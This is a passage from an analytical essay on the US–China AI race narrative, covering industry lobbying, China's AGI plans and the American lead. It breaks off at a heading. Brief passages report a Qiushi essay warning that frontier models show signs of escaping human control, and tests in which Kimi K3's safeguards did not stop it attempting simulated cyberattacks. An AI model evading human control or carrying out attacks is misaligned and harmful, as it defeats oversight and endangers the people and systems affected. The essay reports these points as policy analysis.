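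Critics see this as a sign that people value the race story because it helps them justify their demands. The suspicion is reasonable, but the change of government also explains the switch. Biden's officials listened to Anthropic, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and research institutes that worried about AGI. Trump's officials came from a different circle, with ties to Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir and Scale AI. The two groups held different beliefs, so both could have been sincere when they spoke of a "race".

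Liu concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". She also reports that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI, though their companies invest far less in it than American companies do.

### What the critics call a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar case on his own in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The reasoning, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that a "race needs at least two competitors trying to win".

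The critics do think there is a race to AGI. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that American companies are racing each other, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". This would explain why China is so useful to the companies. If a federal safety law slowed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally, none of them could object that it would lose ground to the others. To argue that the law would make them fall behind, they need a competitor it doesn't cover, and China is the obvious one.

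Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke use the word "fiction" for a narrow claim about Beijing's intentions, that China's government is now racing to AGI in order to dominate the world. They accept that the two countries will be rivals in AI, as they are in other fields. Many of the companies' arguments don't rely on the claim they reject. Krishnan's case for exports assumes only that Chinese companies want foreign customers, and Microsoft's Brad Smith needed only the example of Huawei's success in 5G when he warned the Senate about losing foreign markets. The criticism applies more to Marc Andreessen's and Leopold Aschenbrenner's arguments, which rest on a Chinese bid for dominance.

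### The argument before ChatGPT

The critics' strongest evidence is how companies used the argument between 2017 and 2022, because much of that use had nothing to do with AGI. The earliest case did concern AGI. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

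If the account is right, it is very damaging, because Altman was describing a specific secret programme to people whose job was to know about such programmes, and asking them for money. But the account relies on officials' memories of a conversation years earlier, and the verdict comes from one official. OpenAI was also still a non-profit in 2017, so Altman was seeking funding for its research, not a return for shareholders.

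The evidence about Facebook is firmer because some of it is in writing. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes when he testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data. In case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, the notes included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in the technology industry, included the notes in a 2023 record of such arguments. Zuckerberg gave his warning about facial recognition in the same week of testimony, so he was ready to invoke China against two unrelated kinds of regulation.

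A year later Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the size of American technology companies should remember that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the House was considering a set of bills to limit the power of the largest platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. Its objections varied in quality:

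- One bill would have made large platforms share data and work with other companies' services. The association warned that foreign companies might get the data. Congress could have dealt with that by excluding them.
- Another would have restricted mergers by American platforms but not by foreign ones. That is a real asymmetry, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane made much the same point about state AI laws four years later.

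Twelve former senior defence and intelligence officials then signed a similarly worded letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies. A reader who trusted the letter because retired officials seemed to have no stake would have been misled. None of the bills became law, but many bills fail, so the letter may have made little difference.

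Next, in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could weaken American companies when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". AI Now objects that such warnings portray China as unregulated. By 2022 China had passed data protection laws, and its regulators had fined Alibaba and Tencent under competition law. AI Now does not claim that China's privacy laws are sufficient or well enforced.

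The fines are weaker evidence than they look. As AI Now acknowledges, some scholars think Beijing used the threat of competition enforcement to make its companies follow industrial policy. If they are right, China did not give up any advantage by fining Alibaba. Sandberg's prediction was also about break-ups, which are much more severe than fines.

The third area AI Now documents is public spending, where companies used competition with China to ask the government for help as well as to resist its rules. A proposed National AI Research Resource would give academics the computing power that only large companies can afford. AI Now warned that the government would probably rent the computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a plan to reduce dependence on those companies would end up paying them. In its later work, AI Now presents this kind of support as the main benefit of the arms race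 for American companies, which receive "patronage" from their own government and potentially from others.

AI Now also records that the White House rejected the companies' argument, at least in competition policy. Biden's 2021 order on competition said that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it on AI and defence. Schmidt chaired it, and the commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter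 controls on chipmaking equipment.

The commission closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work with private money. Schmidt modelled it on a Cold War Rockefeller study project. A year later, Schmidt's project warned that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its lead, and favoured "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI.

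Some scholars call Schmidt a "hybrid" expert, someone who combines technical knowledge, corporate leadership and influence over policy. A hybrid expert tells officials what the problem is, whereas a lobbyist asks them for something on behalf of a known client. The role is unusually powerful in AI because the technology is hard to understand, has many uses and is judged largely by what it might do later. Officials can check a claim about steel production against statistics, but in 2021 the people best able to judge a claim about future AI mostly worked for the companies building it. On this account, Schmidt, working outside both the civil service and ordinary lobbying, turned a specialised technical field into a contest for national survival.

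Schmidt had money at stake, since he still owned a large holding in Google's parent company, Alphabet. But *The Bridge Builder* (2022), a profile in The Wire China, found it unclear why he had turned to the rivalry, and suggested that China's stated goals had a big impact on him. The evidence for the hybrid account comes from policy documents, news reports and public statements from 2015 to 2023. These show that officials said certain things after Schmidt did, but they can't show what the officials would have thought without him.

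Some would probably have thought the same. Robert Work, the commission's vice-chairman, was deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017 and had pressed the Pentagon to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In April 2017, three months before China published its plan, he set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. After Google's employees protested against the company's part in Maven, Google decided not to renew the contract. At that point the Pentagon was keener on military AI than Google, which could have profited from it.

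Schmidt has not always argued for racing. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he wrote that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete, and that the United States and China should continue to collaborate where their interests overlap. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Four months later Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that such an approach could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

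A cynic could reply that a Manhattan Project would have put the government in charge of the technology, which an investor in private companies might not want. Still, Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement about winning an "AI war" six weeks before. And in December, Schmidt (2025) argued in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that the United States had to compete on all fronts. Both men seem to believe in the rivalry and to fear where it could lead.

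### The Senate's oversight hearings

The hearings that followed ChatGPT's release offer a more systematic test, because a researcher can study all the testimony instead of choosing striking quotations. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Twenty-one people testified over a total of 15 hours.

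Leach used thematic analysis, which involves labelling passages by the ideas in them and then grouping the labels into broader themes. In the first of three stages, Leach listed the witnesses in a table to see who had been left out. The witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach found that they told stories about AI's past and future that favoured certain kinds of regulation and made the alternatives look anywhere from "infeasible" to "anti-American".

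The last of these is the national framing that the other critics describe. It turns a dispute about what a rule would do into a question of loyalty, so a senator who supports the rule has to defend their loyalty as well as the rule. But the finding only partly supports the critics' case, because a witness can call a rule un-American without mentioning China, for example by appealing to free enterprise.

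Altman called for licences at the first of the hearings, in May 2023, so the industry did not come only to resist rules. Leach's concern is broader, however. If companies supply most of the witnesses, they can shape what legislators think AI is and which rules seem sensible, and a licensing scheme designed with their help may suit them well. Leach chose early hearings because lawmakers have the most freedom before investment and habits have built up around a technology.

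Thematic analysis depends heavily on who does the labelling, and another reader might have classed some of the same passages as ordinary patriotism. The senators also chose the witnesses, so the industry's dominance reflects whom they thought worth hearing as well as the industry's efforts to be heard.

### Does it matter who profits?

When a company has a stake in a claim, its statements are weaker evidence for the claim, but that doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese race nine times out of ten if the race were real, and eight times out of ten if it were not. Someone who had thought the race as likely as not should, after hearing the warning, put the chance at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. The warning should barely raise their estimate, but it shouldn't lower it, and readers of the critics may easily conclude that it should.

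By the same reasoning, statements people make against their own interest deserve more weight. The National Security Commission called the concentration of the AI industry in a few large companies a "threat" to American competitiveness, though few of the technology executives among its members had a commercial reason to say so.

American arms makers and the air force stood to gain from the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many people in Washington believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, although the Soviet Union was a real adversary and was building missiles. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerate a foreign threat. They think some promoters of the race probably believe in it and others may be inflating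 the danger deliberately.

Many people who did not stand to profit said the same things. In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this view. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, warned that a country behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere", according to Lawfare.

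Some scholars give the state a larger role in promoting the race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how academics and policy writers justify and challenge the comparison with the Cold War. One explanation in this literature is that officials and commentators came to see AI as a security matter because it has both civilian and military uses and China was a rising power. On this account, companies could profit from a fear they had not created. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also argues that the idea that one side must lose came largely from policymakers and think tanks.

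Critics reply that officials learned much of what they believed from commissions that included industry executives and from institutes funded with technology fortunes. Jason Matheny, for example, worked at Schmidt's commission before he helped shape the Biden administration's export controls. This is a fair reply about particular people, but it can't be tested if every official's fear of China counts as further proof of the industry's influence. The critics would need to show that officials with little industry contact were less worried than those with a lot. They have not done so, and Work's early enthusiasm suggests that they might not be able to.

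How much policy the argument has produced is a separate question. Edelman, a guest in a 2026 Brookings discussion, denied that competition with China drives most American policy and thought people relied on that explanation because it is simple.

Collecting quotations can also make the companies look more united than they were. Liu's statement that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it sent the White House in 2025 is true only if one counts the summary. Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the race, and in 2019 the investor Peter Thiel, a member of Facebook's board, used the rivalry with China to attack Google in *The New York Times*. Many people seem to have discovered separately, rather than through a joint campaign, that the same argument works in Washington, which is close to what Samm Sacks described.

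Graylin's position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* fits this evidence better than either side's. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but objects to a strategy based on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently.

### Who pays the critics

The critics' own interests deserve the same scrutiny they give the companies'. Hashim edits Transformer, which published Liu's article, and co-wrote the paper on which the article is based. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist, and once gave OpenAI $30m. Liu discloses most of these ties. The article also criticises its own funder's allies, which counts in its favour.

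The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, paid to set up Ó hÉigeartaigh's research centre at Cambridge. He and Loke want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, and cooperation is much easier to argue for if China is not racing. AI Now's leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI while its chair, Lina Khan, was trying to rein in the largest technology companies, so they were on one side of the antitrust fight they describe.

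The critical works are also closely connected. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, *When the Chips Are Down* and the essay in The Wire China. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their account of where the race story came from. The Bennett School of Public Policy, another part of his university, published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays that challenges the same story. Readers who doubt the critics' motives can start with Zuckerberg's notes and *Politico*'s findings about the twelve officials, which don't depend on any of these people.

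## Is China racing towards the same goal?

Zuckerberg's notes show how useful American companies found the race, but evidence of what China is doing has to come from China's own plans, companies and spending.

People who say that China is racing may mean that it competes with the United States in AI, as it does in cars and solar panels. They may instead mean that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, or that the Chinese government is directing money and chips to reach it first. A government could want to outsell the United States in every market without giving AGI much thought, yet speakers in Washington often present evidence of competition as proof of a state race to AGI.

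Few dispute that the United States and China are competing over AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He found the new plan strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan, including in its military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". Chinese commentators also describe a race. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, described an escalating "model race" in which China kept narrowing the gap.

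### What the government has committed itself to

In the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington, China's State Council called for the country to keep level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Americans were right to read this as an ambition to lead, but China could reach all three targets without AGI.

Under the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the Chinese government wants take-up of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society gave a slower timeline on *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast: 70 per cent of industry within four or five years and 90 per cent within nine or ten. Both versions set targets for how widely AI is used, and China can't meet them just by training a better model than OpenAI's.

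China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions general AI in one clause. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In Euclera's English translation, the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other techniques "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator seems to have added "actively", because the Chinese sentence quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says only that the government will explore.

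The clause on general AI has no number, deadline or budget. The planners were more definite about other goals. They promised about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations. For chips and machine tools, they promised "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs".

A second reference appears in a list of brain-research projects, where the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is firmer than a promise to explore, and it deserves more attention than it gets. But the list also includes work on brain diseases, and it appears in a box that covers nuclear fusion and polar exploration, so the system looks more like a research project than a national effort to beat the United States.

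Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, noted in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. She inferred that officials see it as a longer-term goal. She also noted that the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general-purpose AI". The wording is weak evidence of a different goal, because Chinese researchers who do want to build AGI use the same term. Zhu Songchun, for example, runs an institute in Beijing that has the term in its name.

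On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, explained how it would balance AI's development with safety. Zhou Yifei (周逸斐, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, reported four tasks from Wang Ruomeng, one of the agency's officials:

- **Rules:** speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.
- **Supervision:** give companies time to adjust, and "sandboxes" in which they can test products under supervision.
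- **Shared responsibility:** get developers to disclose risks and report incidents.
- **Social effects:** watch for job losses, deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots.

None of the four is a commitment to reach AGI. The promise of a law is also weaker than it sounds, because China still had no single national AI law, as Caixin (财新网) noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and the agency had already promised in July to speed up work on one. At the same press conference, Wang's colleague Ren Zhongbao promised a "whole-of-nation" push on core technologies and described 136 showcase projects for putting new technology to use.

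### What Chinese companies want

Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese labs share the American mindset. That estimate looks too low, since DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all stated AGI as a goal, but it may be about right if one counts only companies that stake everything on AGI.

Chinese AI companies' ambitions may be growing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they share the Americans' goal but not the belief that whoever reaches it first will dominate everyone else.

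Researchers also disagree about what AGI would be. According to Transformer, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, argue that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Someone who believes this will put more money into robots and less into ever larger language models. But DeepSeek and Zhipu build large language models, much as OpenAI does, so this disagreement doesn't show that all of China is pursuing a different goal.

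Graylin's account of DeepSeek's origins makes a state plan seem unlikely. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that had bought a cluster of chips for trading. When the government restricted that kind of trading, he turned to AI. Graylin said officials took no interest until DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, and then scolded Liang for giving away such good work.

Officials have since become interested. In July 2026 the planning agency praised DeepSeek and Moonshot by name for models with around a trillion parameters, according to IT Home's (IT之家) *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). Such praise is far from an instruction to build AGI.

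### Money and computing power

In the table below, the spending figures come from Graylin, and the funding figures for OpenAI and Zhipu come from Transformer. The chip figures come from an estimate that Anthropic cited in May 2026 and are scaled so that Nvidia's output equals 100.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI, 2026 | over $1tn | $50bn to $80bn |
| Investment in one developer, as reported in 2026 | OpenAI: $13bn from Microsoft alone | Zhipu: about $2bn from all investors |
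| Computing power of chips made, 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: 4 |

By Graylin's figures, the United States spends at least 12 times as much on AI as China. He gave them in conversation and did not say what he had counted, so they are rough. They may well leave out some state support for Chinese companies. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, noted that loans to small and medium-sized Chinese technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500bn) by the end of 2025. Most of that money probably went to firms with little connection to AGI. Even if Graylin missed half of China's AI spending, the United States would still spend at least six times as much.

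The spending gap is good evidence that China is not now trying to reach AGI first by outspending the United States, but much weaker evidence about what China wants. A developer a few months behind can copy methods that others paid to discover, and a country that cannot buy the best chips will spend less on them however much it wants AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, including its factories and industry-specific data. That strategy may be sensible while China is short of chips, and China might change it if the shortage ended.

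### Has Beijing centralised computing power?

Transformer reported that a serious state-led effort to develop AGI would require centralising computing power, and that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to do so. However, the Five-Year Plan calls for national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters".

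Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explained in the DigiChina forum why the Chinese government wants a national network that sends computing work to wherever machines are idle. Local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand or power for them. Chinese organisations also tend to run their own machines, so scarce chips are spread across many small data centres. About 28 per cent use cloud services, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The government also wants more control over where new data centres are built.

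Such a network helps a hospital or factory that needs a little computing power. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in constant contact with each other, and idle machines linked by ordinary long-distance connections are a poor substitute. Beijing is therefore centralising decisions about where to build and how to share computing power, without handing the chips to one project.

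The current distribution of chips supports the same conclusion. According to Graylin, a Chinese food-delivery company trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. A government saving chips for a national AGI project would be unlikely to leave that many with a food-delivery company. China also has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, so its developers are dividing a small supply of chips among many projects.

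The ultra-large clusters could change this. If the government builds one, it will have to decide who may use it, and a single developer could get most of its capacity. So far the government has committed only to studying whether to build them.

### Chip factories and the army

Those who believe in a state race can point to China's support for chipmakers, which Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, described in the forum. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when officials compare bids for government contracts. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final, because companies need to support domestic hardware to win large public contracts. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have also reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half.

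This is a serious effort, but it fits either reading. A government would subsidise chips if it wanted to reach AGI first, but also if it wanted AI in every factory and feared that the United States might cut off its chip supply. Sun thinks the state makes it cheaper for companies to do what it wants, rather than telling them which models to build.

In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the Party theory journal Red Flag Manuscripts, Yang Jianlei named advanced training chips as one of China's main bottlenecks. He hoped the shortage would free China from the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. He had an obvious reason to favor a different approach, since China cannot get the chips. But he also wanted China to move from following to leading, so even a writer who rejects the American method may want China to win.

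Military uses give Americans a more solid reason to worry. According to the defence publisher Janes, the Chinese government's Five-Year Plan gives priority to what the army calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. This does not require AGI, since a drone that can find a target without a pilot is dangerous even with a far simpler model. Someone who thinks the race to AGI is a fiction can therefore still want to keep advanced chips away from China's army, for the same reasons that apply to other weapons technology.

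### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage word for word on 27 November in an online digest, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

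jacquesthibs reported that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautioned that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

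The essay is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing sees AI as another general-purpose technology. Transformer had cited an article in which the planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, neither of which can develop goals of its own. Five months before the *Qiushi* essay, Yang had written that AI was a tool of production without independent consciousness, and had blamed the panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology. If senior officials now expect a sudden explosion of intelligence, they accept one of the ideas that led Biden's officials to think a short lead could be decisive, and they might conclude that China must get there first.

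It is just as much a problem for the claim that China would keep racing whatever the danger. Officials who think AI could threaten human survival have a reason to want limits on it, including on Chinese developers. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Beijing also warned in its AI safety framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke noted, although it dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering".

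The rest of the essay supports neither conclusion strongly. The warning is one sentence in a passage that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control at all times, but does not call for slowing it down. Qing Yuan also attacks export controls and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. Wang's four tasks, from two weeks earlier, don't mention loss of control. The essay shows that the idea has reached an important Party journal, but not that it guides the government's spending.

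### How analysts read the same record

Sheehan told Transformer that the Party's leaders have long asked what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the AI+ Initiative continues this approach. Kyle Chan of Brookings agrees that China is racing, but towards efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this to both the limits on Chinese industry and Beijing's priorities.

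Graylin goes furthest, calling the claim that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS". He thinks Beijing wants AI that is good enough to use in as much of its industry as possible. His evidence on spending and adoption is good, but he combines two claims, that China does not believe in a race to AGI and that such a race would be a mistake for anyone. China's leaders could be pursuing AGI even if he is right that they shouldn't.

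By contrast, *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes China as "mobilizing the power of the state to close the gap", though it concedes that none of the governments or companies has a clear idea of what winning would look like. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reads the Five-Year Plan much as Sheehan reads the AI+ Initiative, as putting wide use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier, yet it urges American and European officials to treat the plan as a warning. Both accounts support the claim that China competes hard, but neither depends on China having a state project to reach AGI first.

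The more serious disagreement is about the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI. His prediction is consistent with everything Sheehan says about the present, and the *Qiushi* essay makes it a little more likely. But an American company that tells Congress China is already racing to AGI is making a stronger claim, which the public record does not support.

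The American government has not gathered the country's chips into one AGI project either. Private companies are racing, with Washington's encouragement. If that makes the United States a competitor in a race to AGI, then DeepSeek and Zhipu might make China one as well, although with far less money. It would be unfair for critics to require a state-run project of China but not of the United States.

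How Beijing allocates scarce chips is the best indication of whether it wants to reach AGI first or mainly wants AI in wide use. Chips used to train a frontier model are unavailable to the hospitals and factories covered by the government's adoption targets. A government trying to reach AGI first would probably, at some point, build a very large cluster, reserve it for one or two developers and accept slower adoption elsewhere. It would probably also stop those developers from releasing their best models openly, because rivals could download them too. A government that mainly wanted wide use would probably rent the cluster to many users and keep encouraging open releases.

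So far the second pattern fits better. According to ifeng (凤凰网), in *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), the planning agency said in November that China would continue to encourage open development. By then, Chinese open models had accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads worldwide over the past year, and American ones for 15.8 per cent. A secret project could go unnoticed for a while, but it would need a great many chips, and China does not have many that it could use in secret.

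## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

Whatever goal China is pursuing, its best models are only months behind American ones, so companies can plausibly tell Congress that even a short delay would be damaging. Whether a particular safety rule would make the United States lose its lead depends on how long the lead is and how long the rule would delay American companies.

### How long the lead is

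The Commerce Department's estimate of eight months comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. CAISI (2026) treated 35 models as students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks, or standard tests, as exam questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and took the chance that the model solves the task to be

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the actual results. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

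By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released only two months earlier. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 100 per cent. On an unpublished CAISI test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to a published test, sometimes without meaning to, so the unpublished tests deserve more trust. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were further behind closed ones on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

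Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method. He counted the days since a closed model first reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The count was 93 days on 3 December, but only 64 on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so two careful analysts can differ by a month just because they measured on different dates.

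The size of the gap also depends on what is tested. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, put the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open models lag by three months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

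Whether China appears to have caught up with the United States can depend on the task, as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 shows. When the model came out in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American advantage gone. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

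All these estimates compare publicly available models. As Raschka warns, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer or shorter. Most of the estimates also compare open models with closed ones, which measures the lead only because the best open models are Chinese. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Three months is a fair estimate of the lead for general use, and six to eight months for cybersecurity and other work that public tests measure poorly.

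### The three premises of deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three premises hold. The lead must last, the rules must slow developers enough to matter, and winning must make the country safer even after counting the new dangers. He thinks all three are false, though his case against deregulation requires only one to be false.

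Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109bn of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3bn. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication of models, and researchers who take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

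His figures exaggerate how fast the lead shrank. He also cites a test of general knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but a gap in points has to shrink when both models approach full marks. His series also stops just after DeepSeek released R1, when *How far behind are open models?* found the gap at its smallest. Still, every estimate from 2026 puts the lead at months rather than years, as his argument requires.

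Supporters of deregulation can accept that the lead is short and reply that even a small delay would then be enough to lose it. Abiri answers that a lead which disappears in months is not worth much. Who is right depends on what a country could do with a few months' lead. Abiri concedes that if a year of superiority brought decisive advantages, giving up safety rules for it might be rational. His evidence that leads are short will therefore not persuade someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly and settle the contest.

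Abiri shows that Chinese companies have to follow rules too, which weakens the claim that rules bind only the American side. Since 2023, they have had to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, and 346 services had completed registration by March 2025. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months, which is the best evidence in his article that reviews can be slow.

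His other examples come from outside AI. British financial start-ups that tested products under their regulator's supervision were authorised 40 per cent faster than firms using the usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress modernised the system in 1992. Both examples show that a well-run review is quicker than a badly run one, but neither compares review with no review. A 9.9-month wait would also be longer than the American lead, as estimated by CAISI.

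The third premise is the hardest to test because most of the dangers lie in the future. Abiri expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody controls. American rules can only partly prevent this. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it within days. If Chinese developers release comparable models a few months after American ones, American rules can delay the danger only by about those few months. Defenders can use that time to fix their software, which improves security, but less than Abiri promises.

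### What the rules cost

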